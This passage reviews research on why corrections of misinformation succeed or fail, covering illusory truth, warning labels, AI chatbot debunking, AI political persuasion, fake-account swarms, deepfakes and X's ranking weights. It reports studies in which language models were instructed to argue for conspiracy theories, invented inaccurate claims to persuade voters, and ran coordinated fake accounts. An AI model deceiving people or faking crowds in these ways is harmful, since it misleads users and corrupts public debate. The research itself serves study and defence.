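People often keep relying on misinformation even when they have just read a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. They usually study it with a made-up news story, and *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction* describes the standard version. Participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says that the liquids did not cause the fire. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect occurs even in people who remember the correction.

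Misinformation can still influence people strongly after they see a correction. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis of 52 results, found that corrections reduced the influence of misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but that 0.75 to 1.06 remained.

One explanation is that people want a complete account of what happened. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, they may prefer a wrong story to an incomplete one if a correction rules out one cause of the fire without offering another. The baker replied with a clean inspection report, which told customers that the bread was safe but didn't explain why three families fell ill. Telling customers that the families had a stomach virus would probably have persuaded more of them.

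Continued influence can be rational. Someone who thinks a correction has a one in five chance of being wrong should still give the original claim some weight. The effect is harder to justify in people who accept the correction but still reason as if they had never read it.

### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. This is called the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read some statements and later rate how true they are, along with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations after correction for publication bias. The effect for news headlines was only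 0.17.

The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect a month after the first reading. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Van der Linden and colleagues add that most of the increase comes from the first few exposures. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect even in people who disagreed with the claims.

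Repetition is a more direct problem than the backfire effect was for the premise that people who see a correction believe it, because repeating a claim changes beliefs without giving people any reason to believe the claim. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between its effects on true and false statements. In Scott Alexander's terms, repetition is a symmetric weapon, because it helps whichever side repeats its claims more often.

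In the same meta-analysis, the effect nearly vanished when participants had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they read it. When the first reading came with a sign that the statement was false, such as feedback or a warning about its source, repetition on average made the statement seem less true.

Fact-checkers have worried that repeating a claim to refute it spreads the claim. These results suggest that the risk is small if the refutation appears with the claim. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people were then more likely to recognise the correction later.

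### Warning labels and the implied truth effect

A platform can attach a short warning label to a false post instead of a full rebuttal. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a review of the evidence by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that such labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6 per cent on average, and by 12.9 per cent among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Labels may do less to stop a claim from gaining credibility through repetition. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit against this effect, though they had only five results to analyse.

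Warning labels can also change how people read posts that don't have one. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues showed participants headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. These participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

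A made-up example shows why a sensible reader might react this way. Out of 100 posts, 50 are false, and fact-checkers have labelled 20 of those. Of the 80 unlabelled posts, 30 are false, or about 38 per cent, so a reader is right to trust an unlabelled post a little more than before the labelling. But if she assumes that fact-checkers catch 45 of every 50 falsehoods, she will expect only 5 of every 55 unlabelled posts to be false, or about 9 per cent. She will then trust the 30 unlabelled false posts too much, even though the labels warned her about the other 20.

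Pennycook and his colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing label no longer suggested that someone had checked the story. A real platform would have to check many more posts to do this. An easier remedy might be to tell users how few posts have been checked.

### Belief, attitude and behaviour

Someone who accepts that a claim is false may still not change their opinion of the person who made it, or may change that opinion without acting differently. Researchers therefore measure factual beliefs, attitudes and behaviour separately, but people who say fact-checking "works" or "fails" often don't distinguish between them.

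The best-known demonstration comes from the 2016 American presidential election. Nyhan and Reifler joined Porter and Wood, whose results had contradicted their own, to test fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made in his convention speech and in a televised debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on anyone's opinion of Trump.

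This can be reasonable rather than stubborn. A voter who supports a candidate because of his positions on taxes and judges has little reason to abandon him over a wrong crime figure, particularly if she assumes all politicians exaggerate. But it limits what a fact-check can do in an election. Voters became better informed, as Meiklejohn wanted, but there was no sign that this affected their judgement of the candidate.

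Falsehoods, like corrections, often fail to change attitudes. In the first experiment in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, misinformation lowered people's estimates of how many scientists agree about climate change, but did not significantly reduce their worry about it or their support for action. A correction that leaves an attitude unchanged has not failed if the falsehood never changed that attitude.

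The ten-country vaccine study also measured whether unvaccinated people intended to get vaccinated. Neither the misinformation nor the corrections had a detectable effect, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.27 standard deviations or more. With a disease like measles, a smaller change could still determine whether there is an outbreak.

Stating an intention is also different from going to a clinic, and few studies measure what people do. Van der Linden and colleagues cite one from Italy, where media coverage of the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation. Short experiments with one or two messages may miss effects that build up over years. The same could be true of corrections, so a long public campaign might change behaviour even if an online survey finds no behavioural effect.

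Corrections are most likely to prevent harm when people act directly on what they believe. Someone who learns that the election is on Tuesday, not Wednesday, will turn up on Tuesday. Where loyalty, fear or habit also drives the behaviour, correcting the belief may change very little. Fact-checks may influence the people who make false claims more than the people who hear them. Maldita.es describes an Italian study of 55 members of parliament in which those contradicted by fact-checkers told fewer falsehoods afterwards. If fact-checks have this effect, they can reduce misinformation even when audiences ignore them.

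### Sunstein's case against relying on counterspeech

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the courts have overestimated how well corrections work. In *Lies shouldn't get a free pass on social media*, he argues that counterspeech is often ineffective because people initially believe most of what they hear, and some of that belief survives even when they learn immediately that what they heard was a lie.

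Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin. Participants poured sugar into two bottles and chose which to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". Afterwards they were reluctant to eat from the bottle marked cyanide. Sunstein concludes that part of the mind believes the label. But the participants knew that both bottles contained sugar, so the experiment is better evidence of a gap between belief and behaviour than of a lasting false belief.

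The research on continued influence supports him more directly, although corrections usually remove a good part of the false belief, at least for a while. The evidence is weaker than he suggests for his examples of false accusations of sexual harassment and drug use. *Did he or didn't he?* tested retracted accusations in three experiments. The accusations badly damaged people's impressions of the accused, but one experiment found a small lingering effect after the retraction and the other two found none. Song, Chae and Groeling found no lasting "belief echoes", meaning attitudes that stay damaged after a person has accepted a correction.

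Sunstein, who does not want a "Ministry of Truth", would prefer platforms to make the most harmful lies less visible and to remove them only when they seriously threaten health, safety or democracy. The illusory truth effect is probably the best argument for this, though he doesn't mention it. If the first few exposures do most to make a claim believable, reducing them may prevent more false belief than a later correction can remove. But a platform that acts that early will often have to guess which claims are false, like the administrator of the bakery group.

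## What AI-generated speech changes

In most experiments on corrections, everyone reads the same short text, which the researchers wrote in advance. A large language model can instead answer the reasons each person gives for believing a claim, and do so for millions of people at very little cost. It can also argue for a false claim in the same way.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether tailored answers work better. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM, condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. The LLM then spent three rounds of messages, about eight minutes in all, trying to persuade them that the theory was false.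 A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

In the first experiment, confidence fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Among people whose theory concerned fraud in the 2020 election, it was about 11 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the effect had not measurably faded. Several studies of ordinary fact-checks, by contrast, found that most of the effect had gone within weeks.

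These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. *Science*, which published it, later issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about unresolved problems. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described, and that faulty code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still shows a fall of about 20 per cent that persists at two months. Brendan Nyhan, whose early work popularised the backfire effect, has reproduced the results with his students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

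In *Just the Facts*, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the dialogues work by removing possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. The fall was similar when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. But when they told it to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

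This is some of the best evidence that people judge an answer on its merits. People with little trust in AI also moved by about 11 points, so deference to a machine cannot explain most of the effect. But the comparisons could detect only large differences, so a neutral manner may still help a little. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do equally well if they could supply comparable evidence. Few people could, because a volunteer might need to know how steel behaves in a fire for one conversation and how officials check postal ballots for the next.

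Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and only 23 per cent of those who had leaned towards their theory ended up leaning against it.

An article republished by Brewminate reports that people softened their conspiracy beliefs after reflecting on them, with or without a chatbot, and that the most troublesome believers may be unaffected. But reflection doesn't seem to explain the results in *Just the Facts*. Belief in the control group fell by only 1.4 points, and the dialogue had about the same effect when participants rated their belief before writing out their evidence.

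Speed matters as well, because a theory is easier to contain when it is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that dialogues also reduced belief in theories that had just appeared, after the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. But debunking a theory about Kirk's death did not make people less likely to suspect a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting, so each new theory may need its own answer. The answers are also less persuasive if people distrust the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found this for ChatGPT's corrections of misconceptions about economics.

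### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Participants in those experiments had signed up for a study, but people on X, formerly Twitter, ask an AI for corrections of their own accord. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when someone tags it under a post, and many users tag it to ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Some of these requests were insincere, made to mock the person who posted.

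In the same research, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 per cent). But agreement with a divided panel is a poor measure of accuracy. The posts may have been hard to judge, or the raters may have drawn the line between "false" and "misleading" in different places. Neither figure shows how often Grok told a user that a false post was true.

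Chatbots help most with the answer and time premises, because anyone who doubts a post can get a reply within seconds. They help less with reach. An analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which *Fact-check?* also cites, found that Grok's answers often reached only small audiences. Chatbot corrections also depend on someone doubting the post first, and the readers who most need a correction see no reason to ask for one.

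Even so, Grok is answering questions about many posts that have no Community Note. X's users, and now also AI systems, write these corrections, and other users rate them. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that only 4.9 per cent had received a note.

If a million people put the same question to one model, they all share its mistakes. Condorcet's argument that a large group's majority is likely to be right fails for the same reason when everyone copies one commentator. The model's developer can also change its answers for everyone at once. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Partisans may also rely on different models. People who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

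### Arguing for the falsehood

If facts are what make the dialogues work, an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory should be at a disadvantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers told an LLM to argue for or against each participant's theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

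| Model and instructions | AI argues against the theory | AI argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Truth had no consistent advantage except where the AI's instructions required accuracy. This counts against Scott Alexander's view that argument is an asymmetric weapon, one that favors the side that is right, because an LLM that is free to invent evidence can always produce more, and few people can check a claim in the middle of a conversation. In the experiments with GPT-4o, participants even rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's.

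The accuracy rule reduced the misleading effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes began listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. An AI can still mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to mention, like the propagandist in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

Debunking had the stronger effect on other measures. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those whom the AI misled. Debunking also made people much less willing to post in support of the theory, while the misleading conversations had little effect on what they would post. When misled participants learned in a second conversation what had been false, their belief fell below its starting point. This last result is encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly who had heard which lies and could correct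 them at once, which is not possible outside a laboratory.

The developer's choices mattered too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where researchers told it to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models followed the instruction in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. A company can therefore build an advantage for truth into its own model, but that doesn't stop a propagandist from using a different one.

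### Persuading voters

Fact-checks of Trump's 2016 speeches corrected people's beliefs without changing their opinion of him. Chatbots, however, have moved voters towards candidates they opposed. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before three national elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

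For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They add that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than personality, which may explain why they succeeded and the fact-checks had not.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by having 19 LLMs discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that AI would exploit personal data. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive.

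Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that they were often wrong. They used an AI system whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The table compares an average conversation with one that used the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
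| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

On these figures, a listener hears about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and six or seven in the most persuasive kind. But the inaccurate claims do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both election studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

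A human opponent would struggle to check claims as fast as an AI makes them. If checking a claim takes five minutes, checking 22 takes nearly two hours, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Debating skill may not help either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, and found the AI more persuasive. Building a persuasive AI also doesn't take a large company's resources. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose the small model's most persuasive replies.

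### Fake crowds

An AI system can also pretend to be many people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts, called AI swarms, that work towards a common goal with little human supervision. Each account keeps its own identity and memory, writes in its own style and adjusts to how people respond. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text repeatedly, which made them easier to detect.

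The paper is a forecast based on what LLMs can already do, and it does not measure the effect of a swarm on an election or on public opinion. But the jury theorem shows why a fake crowd could do so much damage.

In the earlier crowd of 101 people, each person is right 55 per cent of the time and the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If ten fake accounts that all support the wrong answer join the crowd, the apparent majority is right only about half the time. With 20 fake accounts the figure is about 16 per cent, and with 30 it is about 2 per cent. A bigger crowd gives no protection. When each person is right 55 per cent of the time, one fake account for every ten real people is enough to make the apparent majority right only about half the time, whatever the size of the crowd.

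That calculation assumes that real people ignore the fake accounts. If the fake accounts influence them, as in the cascade model, an operator might need only two, provided that those two went first and nobody suspected them.

People who judge a claim only by the reasons given for it are less easily misled by fake accounts, because repeating a bad argument from a thousand accounts doesn't make it any better. But nobody has time to investigate every claim, so it makes sense to give some weight to what other people think, as long as those people are real. Fake accounts can also exploit the illusory truth effect, in which repetition alone makes a claim seem more true.

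Readers who know about AI swarms can discount what they see, but they will also discount what real people post. A politician who receives 10,000 angry messages from real voters can then tell the press that the messages came from bots.

### The liar's dividend

In a 2019 article on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain by dismissing real recordings as fake. They predicted that this benefit would grow as people learned how easy it was to fake a recording, so public education campaigns about deepfakes could increase it.

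Suppose viewers see a video of a politician taking a bribe, and every politician in such a video says it is fake, whether or not it is. His denial is therefore worthless as evidence. If 5 in 100 such videos are fake, viewers should be 95 per cent confident that this one is real, but only 60 per cent confident if 40 in 100 are fake. The politician benefits from fakes that other people made, even though the evidence against him has not changed.

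Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the prediction in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals with invented statements in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. These denials won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but did little against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media. The experiments predate cheap tools that can produce convincing video, so denials may now work better against video.

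Deepfakes can leave people unsure what to believe. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a fake video of Barack Obama. More were unsure about it than believed it, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

Counterspeech doesn't work well against the liar's dividend, because the liar is the one making the rebuttal, by claiming that a real recording is fake. Evidence about where the recording came from is more useful, and providing it is closer to disclosure than to counterspeech. Such evidence includes the original file, the name of the person who filmed it, and a second recording from another angle.

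### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns adopted AI video quickly. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports that spending on these ads for the November midterm elections was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000 at most. About 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

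The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI by 11 October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose the use of AI.

That share overstates the amount of deception. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, and an artificial wheat field doesn't mislead voters about the candidate. But one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the ad's makers had fabricated. Labeling an ad like that matters far more than labeling one with an artificial wheat field.

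Brandeis would probably have wanted the label in large type on the ad itself. But labels on ads could make unlabelled fakes more believable, as they can with headlines. Many states have passed laws on deceptive election content, but Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that the First Amendment protects much of what AI generates.

### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people could already find far more misinformation than they had time to read, and most did not want it, so making it easier to produce would change little.

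Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not deceptive. People could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that AI-made political content accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

The 2026 spending figures make that evidence out of date on how much campaigns use AI, but they don't refute the argument about demand. Spending on ad promotion shows how much campaigns wanted people to see the ads. It doesn't measure whether the ads changed anyone's vote, and an ad made with AI may be no more persuasive than any other.

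Sceptics can also cite *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study also found that tailoring adds little, but it found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

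The sceptics' best remaining argument is that people outside a study may ignore a chatbot that tries to persuade them. The persuasion experiments tested only people who were taking part in a study, and those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may not choose to sit through a long political argument with a machine, in which case even a chatbot that can move opinion by 10 points would not affect them.

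This objection has become weaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters. Far more people talk to the chatbots than to these campaigns and operations, and they start the conversations themselves. Most are talking to assistants that have not been told to favour a candidate. A company that gave its assistant such instructions would not need to buy advertisements or invent supporters. No company is known to have done this in an election, but the experiments suggest that it could work.

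## How AI ranking decides who sees the answer

A correction can persuade only the people who see it. On large platforms, who sees it depends mostly on ranking software, which picks a few dozen posts for each user out of thousands. The software mainly estimates how likely the user is to react to a post, not whether the post is true.

### How a feed works

A feed is the list of posts a user sees when they open an app. Platforms differ in the details, but a typical ranking system builds a feed in four steps.

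1. Gather candidates. The software collects posts that the user might see, some from accounts they follow and some from strangers.
2. Predict actions. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on.
3. Add up. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that the company has chosen for that action. The sum is the post's score.
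4. Sort. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

In an invented example, a company weights a like at 1, a repost at 2 and a reply at 10. The table shows how likely one user is to take each of these actions on a false post and on its correction.

| | Like (weight 1) | Repost (weight 2) | Reply (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False post | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Correction | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

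The user is almost as likely to like the correction as the false post. Most of the gap between their scores comes from replies, which contribute 0.30 of the false post's 0.39. People argue under an alarming claim, as they did in the bakery group, and under the formula even replies that rebut the claim raise the post's score.

A fourfold difference in score can also determine whether a user sees a post at all. If only posts that score above 0.10 fit in this user's feed, the user sees the false post but not the correction. Lowering the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 would reduce the false post's score to 0.12 and the correction's to 0.054, so the false post would still lead, but by about two to one.

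### X's ranking system

X has published more about its ranking than most of its competitors. The description X (2026) released in May follows the same four steps. For the second step, X adapted a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, from xAI's published Grok-1 model. The model takes in what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts whether the user will take each of 15 possible actions on each candidate post. In this role it doesn't write anything or fact-check posts. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that its engineers no longer specify which properties of a post make it relevant.

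When X released an earlier version of the code in January, outside experts complained that it left out the model's weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes one of them, Gregor Wiedemann, who argued that any political slant would now be in the trained model and could not be found by reading the code. He also said that a model trained on users' reactions will learn that anger produces reactions.

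X released the weights in August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote the post | 5 |
| Copy its link to share elsewhere | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report it | −234 |

The weights for likes, reposts and replies have the same ratio here as in the invented example. The negative weights look enormous because they multiply very small probabilities. According to X, a user is on average more than a thousand times more likely to like a post than to report it.

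Those negative weights can hide a correction from the people who most need it. With the invented probabilities and X's weights, the correction scores 0.045. If the user believes the false post and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing "not interested" on the correction, the correction's score falls by 0.043, to 0.002. The same calculation lowers the false post's score for people who dislike it, so each post tends to reach the people who already agree with it.

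*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's code, reports that X gathers a few thousand candidates for each request, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The model scores each candidate independently, so a correction does not score higher for being in the same batch as the post it corrects. X also drops posts that the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. Someone who has read a false post is therefore unlikely to see it in the feed again after somebody attaches a correction.

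Rebuttals written as replies have a further handicap. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code as it stood in early December 2026, reports that X recommends original posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but never their replies. A stranger's rebuttal will then reach mainly the people who open the conversation under the false post. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reports that in July X began to place replies from people the reader already follows higher in the conversation. This helps if a sensible friend has answered the claim, but it could push an unknown expert further down.

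These numbers go out of date quickly. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 reposts, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. By August 2026 it counted for five. In October Elon Musk announced changes that would make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies (Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*). By Mick's count, the penalty for "not interested" has changed four times since August. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies. X says these posts get no credit for the replies they attract, but Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. Without any credit for replies, the invented scores would be 0.09 and 0.05. But a rumour about food poisoning can attract replies without asking for them, so it might never get the label.

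### What ranking promotes

The scoring example assumes that false posts provoke more replies than corrections do. Researchers have not tested that assumption directly in a live feed, but they have measured what engagement ranking promotes.

Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Each rated about ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and about ten of the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest ones, and 46 per cent attacked the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. This counts against the defence that engagement ranking gives people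 what they want, and it fits Goldman and Cox's point that a market supplies whatever it rewards, which here is posts that get reactions.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how the feed affects users. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them finished the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each type of feed.

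Posts in the algorithmic feed had about five times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed. Posts by political activists were 27 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed. Posts by news organisations were 58 per cent less common, and made up about 11 per cent of that feed compared with 27 per cent of the chronological one. This difference in news posts is probably the most relevant finding for the reach premise, because professional journalists produce many corrections. But Gauthier and colleagues did not count corrections, and a news outlet's post may only report a football score or may itself be wrong.

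Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm also changed some of their opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, such as crime and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither their party loyalty nor their dislike of the other party changed measurably. Switching people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no effect on any of these opinions.

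Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people follow. Users who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and they would keep seeing those activists' posts after leaving it. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation could also be some unmeasured difference between people who had chosen the chronological feed and those who had not.

The experiment shows that the choice of posts can change political views within weeks. It doesn't show that ranking misinforms people, because becoming more conservative doesn't mean believing more false claims. X has also replaced its ranking model since 2023.

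### The 2020 studies of Facebook and Instagram

Until then, the best evidence had suggested that ranking made little difference to opinions. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave chronological feeds to randomly selected users, in a study of more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. After three months, they found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, although these users spent much less time on both platforms.

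Facebook users given a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithm. So the spread of falsehood on Facebook can't simply be blamed on ranking and cured with a chronological feed. Meta's algorithm was apparently limiting the reach of some unreliable sources, so the effect of ranking depends on what a company has designed its software to do.

In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Users then saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news of every kind and knew less about current events. The reshared posts had evidently carried a good deal of accurate information too.

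Both experiments had an unusual comparison group. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced temporary emergency changes around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. The chronological feed may have looked worse than usual by comparison. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta study may also have found no effect on attitudes because it only switched the algorithm off, and switching off X's algorithm had no effect either.

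### Why false news spreads faster

Falsehoods had an advantage even before platforms ranked posts. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, about stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. People were 70 per cent more likely to repost the false stories. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, whereas the top 1 per cent of false chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so Vosoughi and his colleagues attributed the difference to human choices. They suspected that people reposted false stories more because they were novel, as these stories were less like what users had recently seen.

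Vosoughi's team had also reported that false stories spread through longer chains of people than true ones. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021, and when they compared true and false stories that had spread to the same number of people, nearly all of that difference disappeared. False stories seem to spread by the same process as true ones, except that each reader is a little more likely to pass them on.

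A small difference in sharing rates between true and false stories can produce a large gap in how far they spread. Suppose each person who shares a true story prompts an average of 0.8 others to share it, and each person who shares a false one prompts 0.9, which is one-eighth more. One initial post then leads to an average of 5 sharers for the true story, counting the first, and 10 for the false one.

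The study's main sample covered only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, and they may pick the most viral falsehoods. Vosoughi and his colleagues got similar results with a separate set of stories that no fact-checking organisation had selected, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The study also compared true and false news in general, and a correction may spread less than an ordinary true story because it interests only people who care about the original claim.

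Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, so most of the data come from before then, when users saw posts in chronological order. Abolishing ranking would therefore not give true posts an equal chance of spreading. A formula that rewards reposts and replies adds to users' existing preference for false posts, and a different formula could counteract it.

### The argument that ranking also carries rebuttals

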